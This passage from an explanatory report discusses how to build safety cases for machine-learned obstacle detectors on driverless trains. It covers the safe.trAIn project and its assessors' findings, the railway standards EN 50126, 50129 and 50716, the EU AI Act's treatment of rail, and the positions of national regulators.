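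A detector's output may be uncertain because the image is noisy, because the training data contained too few similar examples, or because the scene lies outside the detector's intended domain. The safety case would have to show that the developers had reduced all three kinds of uncertainty sufficiently and that a monitor could detect what remained. Zeller and Schnitzer write that the project did not address this. Zeller said in a talk that the prototype partly implemented the calculation of uncertainty and its transfer between components. Both accounts can be true, because a system can calculate an uncertainty value that nobody has shown to be reliable.

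To address data drift, the monitor would have to detect in real time that the scenes are changing or that the detector is getting worse. Methods for both exist, but the project had not applied them to its train. Weiß and colleagues suggest that PROWL could also reveal small, continuous changes. Testing that would require recordings from the same line over months or years.

### Will the obstacles stay the same?

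The project dropped concept drift from its safety case because it assumed that the obstacles would not change significantly over time. Zeller and Schnitzer give the example that "a human will not evolve" during the life of a regional train.

That is true of people's bodies, but not of clothing and vehicles, which change slowly, as described earlier. Vehicles are relevant because the project's goals also included detecting heavy obstacles, which in Zeller's list include cars and lorries as well as trees and rocks. Construction sites will also bring equipment that no designer has seen yet.

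A stricter definition partly justifies the decision. Machine-learning engineers usually call it data drift when the inputs change, and concept drift when the correct answer for the same input changes. A new kind of scooter lying on a crossing is data drift, because "obstacle" was always the correct answer for it. It would be concept drift if, for example, a railway fitted flat equipment between the rails, and an object that used to require braking became a normal part of the track. The railway makes such changes itself and can retest the detector beforehand, but it gets no warning of a new kind of scooter.

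By this definition, leaving out concept drift does little harm if the safety case deals properly with data drift. The safe.trAIn case does not yet deal properly with data drift, so a railway using its method should treat new kinds of object as an open risk, whether it calls them data drift or concept drift.

### Other ways to organise the argument

The safe.trAIn list starts from things that can go wrong with AI. Other methods start elsewhere.

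AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), published by Hawkins and colleagues in 2021, is a general process that follows the life cycle of a learned component. It provides argument templates that lead from safety goals to the evidence each stage must produce. According to Schnitzer and colleagues, it makes no assumptions about the weaknesses of any particular kind of AI. That makes it widely usable, but developers have to identify the weaknesses themselves. Zeller and Schnitzer point to a study that applied AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency brake for cars. The safety argument became huge even though the ODD was very narrow, and they consider it unclear whether the argument was complete.

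Tonk and colleagues at Railenium, a French railway research institute, divide the work by level. Thomas and Conrad describe the Railenium method as having separate activities for the whole train, for systems such as perception that use machine learning, and for the learned software component. Roßbach and colleagues (2024), also writing about railways, divide the work into four activities: describing the ODD and the objects in it, generating test cases, evaluating the AI component, and monitoring it in service.

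| Method | Divides the work by | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Stage of the model's life | Checking that every stage produces evidence |
| Railenium | Level of the system | Deciding whether the train, the perception system or the model should deal with a problem |
| Roßbach and colleagues | Activity | Linking the ODD to tests and monitoring |
| safe.trAIn | Known AI weaknesses | Asking about specific problems that a general process might overlook |

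The methods mostly complement each other. The safe.trAIn cycle already borrows from AMLAS, and a team could assign its 22 concerns to Railenium's levels. For unfamiliar objects, the whole-train level seems especially valuable, because the best remedy may lie outside the learned component. At Taichung, an emergency stop button on the platform might have prevented the collision, but a team examining only a neural network would probably never have considered one.

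### Can a list of concerns be complete?

Zeller and Schnitzer object that it is unclear whether the method of Roßbach and colleagues produces a complete safety case. The same objection applies to Zeller and Schnitzer's own list, and they acknowledge that such lists are not claimed to be complete. They reply that the list reflects the current state of research and is comparable with established ways of identifying hazards, and that users should add concerns specific to their application.

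This is a reasonable defence, since nobody can prove that the hazard list for a conventional signalling system is complete either. But conventional signalling has been in use for decades, and accidents have exposed many omissions from its hazard lists. The list of AI concerns comes mostly from research papers, and no driverless main-line train with learned obstacle detection has a comparable record yet.

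The assessors' reports suggest that the list of 22 concerns is incomplete. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* notes that tools matter much more in machine learning than in ordinary software development, because the training software produces the detector's behaviour from examples. An error in that software can cause an error in the detector that is hard to find. None of the 22 concerns names faulty development tools, and the project did not examine whether its own tools were suitable. The list may leave tools out because existing railway standards already cover them, but a team that worked only through the list could overlook them.

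Even a complete list of concerns would not be enough, because each concern must also lead to the right goals. A system that is robust against six disturbances may still fail under other conditions in the ODD, and Schnitzer and colleagues accept that breaking a concern into smaller goals can lose part of its meaning. They also state that dealing with all the concerns does not give the probability that the system will cause harm. The safety case still needs a miss rate measured on representative encounters.

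### Stating how uncertain the argument is

No part of the safety case is certain, so Thomas and Conrad recommend recording how uncertain each argument in it is. They draw on work by Burton and Herd and by Idmessaoud and colleagues. This record would help an assessor judge how much confidence the whole case deserves and help developers decide what to improve next. For example, if a team is 99% sure of its labels but only 70% sure that its test scenes are representative, it should probably record more scenes before checking the labels again.

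A simple calculation shows how much such doubt matters. Suppose the case concludes that the detector misses at most a share p of obstacles, and experts are confident to a degree c that the argument is sound. If the argument is wrong, the detector misses some larger share q. Then:

expected miss rate ≤ c·p + (1 − c)·q

With p = 1%, c = 95% and q = 10%, the limit is 1.45%. In the worst case, where q is 100%, the limit is almost 6%, mostly because of doubt about the argument. More tests of the same kind would reduce p but help little if the doubt is about whether those tests represent the railway.

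The values of c and q are expert judgements, so the result can look more exact than it is. Multiplying the confidence in separate claims would be even less reliable, because many claims depend on the same assumption. If the test scenes are unrepresentative, the results for robustness, redundancy and the miss rate may all be wrong. The numbers are most useful for finding the weakest parts of a case.

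Thomas and Conrad also recommend writing the safety case during development, so that its gaps can influence the design. In safe.trAIn, test data arrived late and the final safety case was ready only towards the end of the project, which left little time to act on the assessors' findings.

### What the assessors concluded

TÜV Rheinland examined the example safety case. In its final report, *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht (gem. Nr 8.2 NKBF 98) Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, Röhrig (2025) finds that the prototype does not yet detect obstacles well enough for its intended use and that the safety case is in many respects not yet convincing. Röhrig considers the basic method promising but says developers would have to apply it more fully and precisely.

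Several of the criticisms concern steps that depend on judgement. Röhrig was not convinced by the choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds, or by the evidence that the tests were representative and large enough. Heat maps showing which parts of an image influenced a network left too much to the viewer's interpretation. It was also unclear whether the combined system performed better than its separate components. The project had considered using deliberately different detection paths but did not implement them.

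TÜV NORD reached a similar conclusion. The prototype did not reach its required detection range of 600 m, which is about the distance a train needs to stop from 100 km/h under the earlier assumptions. The evidence was also less mature than is normal for conventional software.

The assessment led the project to add a "Section 2½" to the usual structure of a safety case, covering uncertainties in the system's behaviour. Under EN 50129, section 2 of the technical safety report shows that the system works correctly, and section 3 deals with the effects of faults. A detector that misjudges a scene fits neither section well, because it may fail even when no component is faulty. The new section focuses on dangerous errors that tests had revealed but developers could not correct, often because they could not make targeted changes to the training without unwanted side effects.

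This addition is useful because it shows known weaknesses to whoever must decide whether to accept them. But recording an error does not make it acceptable. If the detector is known to miss people lying between the rails, the railway still has to restrict its use, add another safeguard or show that the remaining risk is tolerable.

Meller and colleagues give a more favourable account of the assessment. They report that the assessors found the approach plausible and comprehensible, with reservations because the system was only a prototype, and they describe the result as a basis for approving a driverless regional train. All sides agree that the method has promise, but the TÜV reports are much more explicit about how far the results fell short. Because TÜV Rheinland was also a partner in the project and led the work on the safety requirements, its approval of the method is not independent,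 and its criticism carries more weight.

Röhrig adds that assessing such a system depends more on the assessor's expertise than on checking it against fixed rules. Two competent assessors could therefore disagree about the same threshold. Röhrig also sees no simple way to transfer the safe.trAIn argument to another application, so each new system will need its own. The AutomatedTrain partners avoided the problem, because their obstacle detection relies entirely on non-AI methods, according to Meller and colleagues.

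## What do regulators and standards require?

A safety case must also convince the authorities that let trains onto the network. They approve a learned detector as part of the train, not separately. Boucault and colleagues explain that in the EU, an authorisation covers either a whole vehicle or a whole fixed installation.

The application must therefore describe what data the detector receives, what it outputs, and what the train or its staff do with that output. This makes sense because the same network could be acceptable on a train limited to 30 km/h and dangerous on one that runs at 100 km/h.

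### Who checks the detector

Several organisations examine a new train before it carries passengers.

| Organisation | Task | What it can do about a learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant, usually the manufacturer | Assesses the risks and applies for authorisation | Chooses the safety target and writes the safety case |
| Notified body | Checks the train against the EU's technical specifications for interoperability (TSIs) | Little, because the TSIs specify automatic driving only up to GoA2 |
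| Designated body | Checks the train against national rules | Only as much as those rules cover |
| Assessment body | Independently judges the applicant's risk assessment | Decides whether the evidence is convincing |
| EU Agency for Railways or national safety authority | Authorises the vehicle | Reviews the file, including the other bodies' reports |
| Railway undertaking | Operates the train under its own safety certificate | Monitors the detector in service |

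The Agency authorises vehicles that will run in more than one country. For a vehicle that stays in one country, the applicant can choose the national authority instead.

Notified and designated bodies check a train against written requirements, but hardly any exist for learned perception. Most of the judgement therefore falls to the assessment body. Röhrig found in safe.trAIn that the result then depends heavily on the assessor's expertise.

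*Revision of the ERA Regulation* (2026), from the European railways' association CER, calls for the Agency to concentrate on steering the process and not to repeat work that the other bodies have done. That is reasonable for doors and brakes, which assessors have judged for decades, but less so for a machine-learned detector. A second opinion would be useful there because the detector's acceptance may rest on one assessor's view of whether the test scenes were representative.

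All these checks rest on a principle that Boucault and colleagues call fundamental: a new subsystem must not lower the railway's overall safety level. The principle concerns the railway as a whole, so it does not settle whether better detection at night may offset worse detection by day.

### The three railway standards

Developers and assessors work mainly with three European standards. EN 50126 covers the life of the whole system. The team defines the system and its operating conditions, analyses the risks, and divides the safety requirements among the subsystems. It later validates the result and monitors it in service. For a detector, the team would write the operational design domain (ODD) and decide how many misses the whole train may have as part of this process.

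EN 50129 covers the safety of electronic signalling systems and the safety case. It requires evidence of quality management, safety management and technical safety, which an independent assessor examines.

EN 50716 covers software. The European standards body CENELEC approved it in October 2023 to replace EN 50128, and the two overlapped for three years. In Slovakia, for example, EN 50128 lapsed on 30 October 2026, according to ÚNMS SR's *Railway Applications* (2024), the national edition of EN 50716.

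EN 50716 causes the most difficulty for learned detectors. The standard, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), describes a chain in which engineers turn system requirements into software requirements, then an architecture, then components and finally code, checking each step against the one before. A trained network has no such chain, because training sets the parameters that determine its behaviour.

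### Tracing, coverage and reading

The standard grades techniques by how strongly it advises them at each level.

| Technique | Basic integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing requirements to code and tests | Recommended | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Measuring how much code the component tests run | No recommendation | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Static analysis of components, which includes reviews | No recommendation | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
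| AI and machine learning | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |

Suppose a requirement states that the train must brake for an object within emergency braking distance. In conventional software, an assessor can trace it to a design document, a few lines of code that compare two distances, and the tests of those lines. A neural network might have tens of millions of parameters, and nobody can point to the ones that implement "detect a person lying between the rails".

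CENELEC allows parts that developers cannot trace, provided they show that those parts have no bearing on safety. Developers can show this for a leftover diagnostic routine, but not for the parameters that determine whether the train detects a person.

Thomas and Conrad suggest a partial remedy based on micro-ODDs, which are small, precisely described sets of conditions. Developers would write down the required behaviour for each micro-ODD and add example images. They would then use explanation methods to find the parts of the network that produce this behaviour, to link the requirement to the implementation.

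The link would probably be weak. The same internal features may help the network detect many kinds of object, so the parts of the network linked to different micro-ODDs would overlap. Experts may also disagree about what an explanation method has found, as safe.trAIn's concept test showed. An object that nobody anticipated would have no micro-ODD to trace from.

**Coverage.** Test coverage shows how much of a program the tests have run:

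statement coverage = statements run by the tests / all statements

If a program brakes when an object is closer than the braking distance, one test with a close object can run every statement. Statement coverage is then 100%, but nobody has checked that the train keeps going when the object is far away. Branch coverage requires a second test for that case. These measures are useful because human programmers put different behaviour in different branches.

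A network has few such branches, because it applies much the same multiplications and additions to every image, so high coverage provides almost no information about it. The standard allows other coverage measures if the developer can justify them. There is a precedent in its guidance on graphical modelling, which calls for alternatives because measures designed for ordinary code don't fit. But nobody has an alternative for networks that assessors generally accept.

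EN 50716 requires source code to be readable, understandable and testable. A reviewer who knows what the code should do can see that a programmer wrote "greater than" instead of "less than". The reviewer can also read the code that runs a network, but can't tell by reading a parameter of 0.0132 whether it should have been 0.0123. Thomas and Conrad therefore see testing as the main substitute for reading. Testing meets only some of the standard's aims for verification, and it has all the problems with rare scenes described earlier.

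### "Not recommended" does not mean forbidden

EN 50128, the software standard in 2022, listed AI as a technique for correcting faults and marked it "not recommended". That year, Haxthausen and colleagues cited a paper by Erskine and colleagues for the overstated claim that the standards expressly forbid AI-based software above SIL 1.

EN 50716 broadens the entry to cover AI and machine learning in general, and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 1 and above. If Erskine and colleagues were right about the SIL at which the older restriction began, the new standard is stricter at SIL 1. AutomatedTrain's concept requires that level for its emergency stop.

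Under EN 50716, a developer who uses a technique that is not recommended must explain why in writing. The standard also lists approved combinations of techniques for each integrity level. If a developer uses one of these, the assessor must accept the choice and check only that the techniques were applied correctly. The assessor "may" accept any other combination but does not have to. A team that wants to use a learned detector at SIL 1 therefore has to persuade the assessor that its techniques are acceptable, which a conventional team can avoid by using an approved combination.

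It would also have to argue against the standard's own guidance. Annex C, which is informative and sets no requirements, names four challenges and states that nobody can yet be confident of solving them:

- The training data must be complete enough that a situation missing from them is sufficiently unlikely to occur in service.
- Nobody can inspect the structure of the trained software, so nobody knows what the tests have covered.
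- The network approximates its function statistically, and someone must show that it has learned the right one.
- Small changes to an image can completely change the result, partly because the network learns correlations and not causes.

The first of these is the problem of unfamiliar scenes. Annex C sets a sensible goal for it but gives no figure for "sufficiently unlikely" and no method for estimating the probability.

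Annex C is clearer about the parts that are ordinary software, which are the program that defines the network, the algorithm that trains it and the platform it runs on. If the function needs a SIL, developers must write the program and the algorithm to that SIL, and they would probably treat the platform the same way. Few popular machine-learning libraries were written to a SIL. Boucault and colleagues also ask whether the programming languages used for machine learning are robust enough.

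### Where a learned detector could fit

The same table of techniques recommends two that help somewhat. In diverse programming, separate teams write different programs for the same task. In "safety bag" techniques, an independent monitor stops the main program from doing something unsafe. Both resemble the redundant channels and checkers described earlier.

Another entry, "memorising executed cases", is close to a runtime monitor. The developer records the paths the program takes during approval testing, and in service the system goes to a safe state if the program takes an unrecorded path. Detecting unfamiliar scenes is much harder because it requires deciding how different an image must be to count as new, whereas a path through conventional software is exactly defined.

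Machine learning is easiest to use under EN 50716 at basic integrity, where the standard advises neither for nor against it. In AutomatedTrain's concept, reacting to a person walking towards the track needs only basic integrity, and braking early for a distant obstacle is not safety-relevant. A learned detector could handle both tasks while conventional software controlled the emergency stop.

Under this arrangement, the component whose behaviour is hardest to predict would not get the closest scrutiny, because EN 50716 requires no independent software assessment at basic integrity. The assessment body would still examine the component's role in the train's overall risk, and a railway could ask for a software assessment even so.

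### Changes after approval

After any change, the software must return to an earlier stage of development. The developer must analyse the effects of the change and state what to verify, validate and assess again. CENELEC notes that several small changes can together require a complete retest. Even a small retraining can alter most of a neural network's parameters, so it is safer to assume that a complete retest is needed.

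This makes a learned detector slow to adapt. Haxthausen and colleagues point out that a railway can quickly warn its drivers about a new danger by issuing an instruction. A network needs new training and test data, certification and a software update. If a new type of scooter starts appearing on crossings, drivers could know within days, while a fleet of driverless trains might have to run more slowly there for months.

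### An amendment that leaves the rule alone

CENELEC is amending EN 50716 because users have misunderstood what it provides on AI. EVS's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), a notice from Estonia's standards body, states that the amendment will not change the fundamental requirements, partly because safety-critical fields lack mature standards for verifying AI.

The draft says that the table of techniques mainly covers the architecture of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to development tools. DIN's *Railway Applications*, the German project page, adds that a reorganised Annex C will cover AI tools throughout software development. This will mostly help programmers who want AI to write or test conventional code, and will do little for a company that wants a neural network to control a brake.

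Formal consultation on the draft began in April 2026, and CENELEC's status record, *Railway Applications* (2026), gives April 2027 as the planned publication date. The "not recommended" mark is therefore likely to stay for some years.

### How the AI Act reaches a train

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its heaviest product duties on high-risk systems. Broadly, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU product law covers and that needs an independent conformity check. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if it has a safety function, meaning that it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them.

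An obstacle detector that controls the brakes clearly meets this definition. Driver assistance is less clear, because the amendment's introductory text excludes systems meant solely for user assistance or automation, and the provider determines the intended purpose. A company might describe a collision warning as assistance, although its only use is to prevent collisions. As with the "advisory" label discussed earlier, the description should not determine whether the system meets the definition.

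A high-risk classification has much less effect on a train than on most products. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. The high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by Section A. The rail interoperability directive is in Section B, for which only a few of the Act's articles apply: the classification rule, a new article on testing, and the final provisions, which amend the sectors' own laws.

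One of those provisions, the European Commission's *Article 106*, deals with railways. It adds a paragraph to the interoperability directive that requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain acts under the directive concerning AI safety components, including those that establish the TSIs.

| Date | What changes | Effect on a learned obstacle detector |
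|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | None directly |
| 27 July 2026 | Article 106 and the 2026 amendments apply | New rail rules on AI safety components must take the requirements into account |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to products in Annex I | Classification as high-risk, but no direct duty to meet the requirements |

A manufacturer of a high-risk detector could therefore have no new technical duties in August 2028, unless the Commission has revised the rail rules by then. Article 106 sets no deadline for that revision. The legislators did set one for machinery. The 2026 amendments moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but also told the Commission to write AI requirements into the machinery rules that apply by 2 August 2028.

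"Take into account" also leaves the Commission a lot of freedom. The requirements are general, and a railway version would have to make them specific.

| AI Act requirement | What a rail rule would have to add |
|---|---|
| Representative data | Which scenes, and in what proportions |
| Automatic records | Which sensor data to keep, and for how long |
| Human oversight | What a control centre can usefully do within a few seconds |
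| Accuracy and robustness | The permitted miss rate per encounter, and the distance at which it applies |

Human oversight is the hardest requirement to apply to a GoA4 train. A person in a control centre can supervise a restart after a stop, but doesn't have time to supervise an emergency stop 100 m from an obstacle. A sensible rule would require human oversight of decisions when there is time for it, and stronger technical evidence for the rest.

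The TSIs have not yet taken this step for driverless trains, so the EU has no common specification of what these trains must detect. The signalling annexes of May 2026 go only up to GoA2 and came two months before Article 106 took effect. CORDIS's *Europe's Rail Flagship Project 2*, a list of results from the R2DATO research project, includes a review of existing GoA3 and GoA4 specifications and a guideline on approving automated trams. Such research may feed into later TSIs but is not binding.

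The two lists can treat similar technology very differently. Cable cars are in Section A, so a learned detector that protects their passengers will have to meet the high-risk requirements directly. According to CRR's *Artificial Intelligence*, Ireland's rail regulator already has a defined role under the Act for cableways, but for railways it is only preparing for possible further responsibilities.

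Metros and trams are a further exception, because they fall under national law rather than the interoperability directive. Article 106 therefore doesn't apply to the systems where learned vision is closest to everyday use, such as collision warnings for trams.

### Testing on real lines

Article 60a, the new article on testing, could matter sooner than the technical requirements. It lets member states allow high-risk AI in trains and other Section B products to be tested under real conditions. To do so, a member state must adopt a framework and notify the Commission. The developer must agree a test plan with the competent authority, and the authorities must remove practical obstacles, including those to using public infrastructure.

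Shadow-mode runs like those on the Stuttgart S-Bahn already happen without this article, because the driver stays responsible. A framework could make it easier to run tests in which the detector controls the train. The article is optional, though, so a developer might get access to real lines in one country but not in another. Tests must comply with the EU's railway legislation, except where its requirements would prevent the testing.

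### What national authorities have said

France's authority, EPSF, has published the most detailed questions in *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a note on the conditions for authorising systems that contain machine learning. EPSF calls the note an initial collection of thoughts and acknowledges that it has no expertise in machine learning, so applicants will have to explain their evidence starting from the basics.

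Boucault and colleagues, who work at EPSF, developed the note's subject into four requirements:

1. The developer must determine and demonstrate how accurate the system is within a stated area of use.
2. Somebody must monitor whether that accuracy lasts.
3. After an accident, investigators must be able to reproduce what the system did.
4. Staff must have the skills and tools to question its output.

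EPSF leaves questions open for each requirement. For accuracy, it asks how many tests would be needed for statistical significance. The formulas described earlier can give that number only once EPSF decides which target applies and what counts as an encounter.

On monitoring, EPSF asks whether certification needs periodic review. It gives examples of small changes, such as a differently tinted windscreen in front of the camera or a new housing for signal lights. A driver would barely notice these changes, but they could affect a neural network.

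Reproducing an accident requires the same version of the software and the same input. EPSF therefore asks whether to freeze learning before service, and whether to record raw or processed sensor data. A ten-megapixel colour camera taking ten images a second produces about 300 megabytes of uncompressed data a second, or roughly a terabyte an hour. Compression would reduce this, but it also changes the pixels, so the software might give a different result on replay than it did on the train. Keeping only the last five minutes uncompressed would take about 90 gigabytes per camera, which seems manageable.

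In Germany, the Federal Railway Authority (EBA) has few standards to apply. Reinel, Beier and colleagues (2025) write in DIN's final report on safe.trAIn that AI-based perception still has no concrete standards or established development processes. The project wrote two standards, which have no official force but may become a basis for later ones. AutomatedTrain kept machine learning out of its safety functions partly because of this lack of established standards.

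Britain is adapting its existing rules. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) published an AI action plan on 28 May 2026 (Railway News, *ORR Launches Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026 UK Railways*, 2026). Under the plan, ORR will update its guidance on the main railway safety regulations, known as ROGS, so that railway companies deal with digital risks in their ordinary safety management. ORR will not create a parallel system for AI, according to Railway News' *ORR Launches Safe AI Plan 2026 for UK Rail and Roads*. ORR planned to finish a digital safety strategy by the end of September 2026.

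This approach avoids duplicate paperwork, and companies must control risk whatever technology they use. But this general duty does not set a target miss rate for developers, and the plan contains no specific approval test for learned obstacle detection.

Haxthausen and colleagues report that the US Federal Railroad Administration has recommended combining several kinds of sensor, both to identify objects and to confirm conditions, such as that the track is clear up to a given point. Confirming conditions is more useful for dealing with unfamiliar objects because it requires positive evidence that the track is clear. The recommendation concerns equipment and is not an approval rule.

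None of the four authorities is known to have authorised a driverless main-line train whose emergency brake depends on a learned detector.

### Borrowing from cars and general safety standards

Thomas and Conrad expect railways to adapt methods from industries that have gone further. The main candidates differ in status as well as content.

| Document | Status | What it offers | What it leaves open for railways |
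|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Specification for road vehicles, published in 2024 | Guidance on AI errors and on system design | Braking distances, and how its methods relate to SILs |
| ANSI/UL 4600 | American standard for autonomous products | Prompts for a safety case covering the whole product | Railway checklists and any required miss rate |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report, published in 2024 | Methods for using AI in safety functions | Any binding requirement |

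ISO/PAS 8800 distinguishes hardware faults and development errors from "output insufficiencies", where the AI works as built but its output is not good enough. Railway standards have no established category for such errors, so safe.trAIn had to add a section to its safety case. A railway could easily adopt the category, but a car maker's evidence would be harder to reuse because a car's detector seldom has to find a person 600 m away.

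ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence* (2024) discusses both acceptance criteria for AI models and designs in which another component supervises the AI. It also examines how far IEC 61508, the general safety standard, applies to AI. The railway standards derive from IEC 61508, so the report's reasoning should carry over fairly well. But a technical report only provides information, so an applicant cannot claim that a system is safe because it complies with the report.

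Aviation is preparing its own standard, ED-324, which had already missed its planned 2024 publication when Thomas and Conrad wrote. They also describe another aviation approach, in which the developer argues for three broad properties instead of following detailed steps. The system's intended behaviour must be right, the system must carry it out correctly, and anything extra it does must be harmless. This approach does not require code coverage, but the developer still has to state the intended behaviour for scenes nobody has described.

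Only UL 4600 has been tried in detail on a train design, and only on paper. Haxthausen and colleagues used it to evaluate the freight and metro concept discussed earlier. They divided the ODD into four modes: normal autonomous, degraded autonomous, remote control, and manual control. If the train cannot determine its exact position, for example, it slows down until it passes a trackside beacon. If it loses a vital function, a person takes over. Conventional software controls the changes between modes, so developers can verify that software under existing standards.

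Their normal mode, however, includes any weather, day and night. UL 4600 requires the developer to define the ODD and support every claim about it, but does not set a detection distance for fog or a number of test encounters at night. Given the sensor evidence described earlier, a cautious assessor would reject that ODD at 120 km/h, but a more lenient one could accept it and still comply with the standard.
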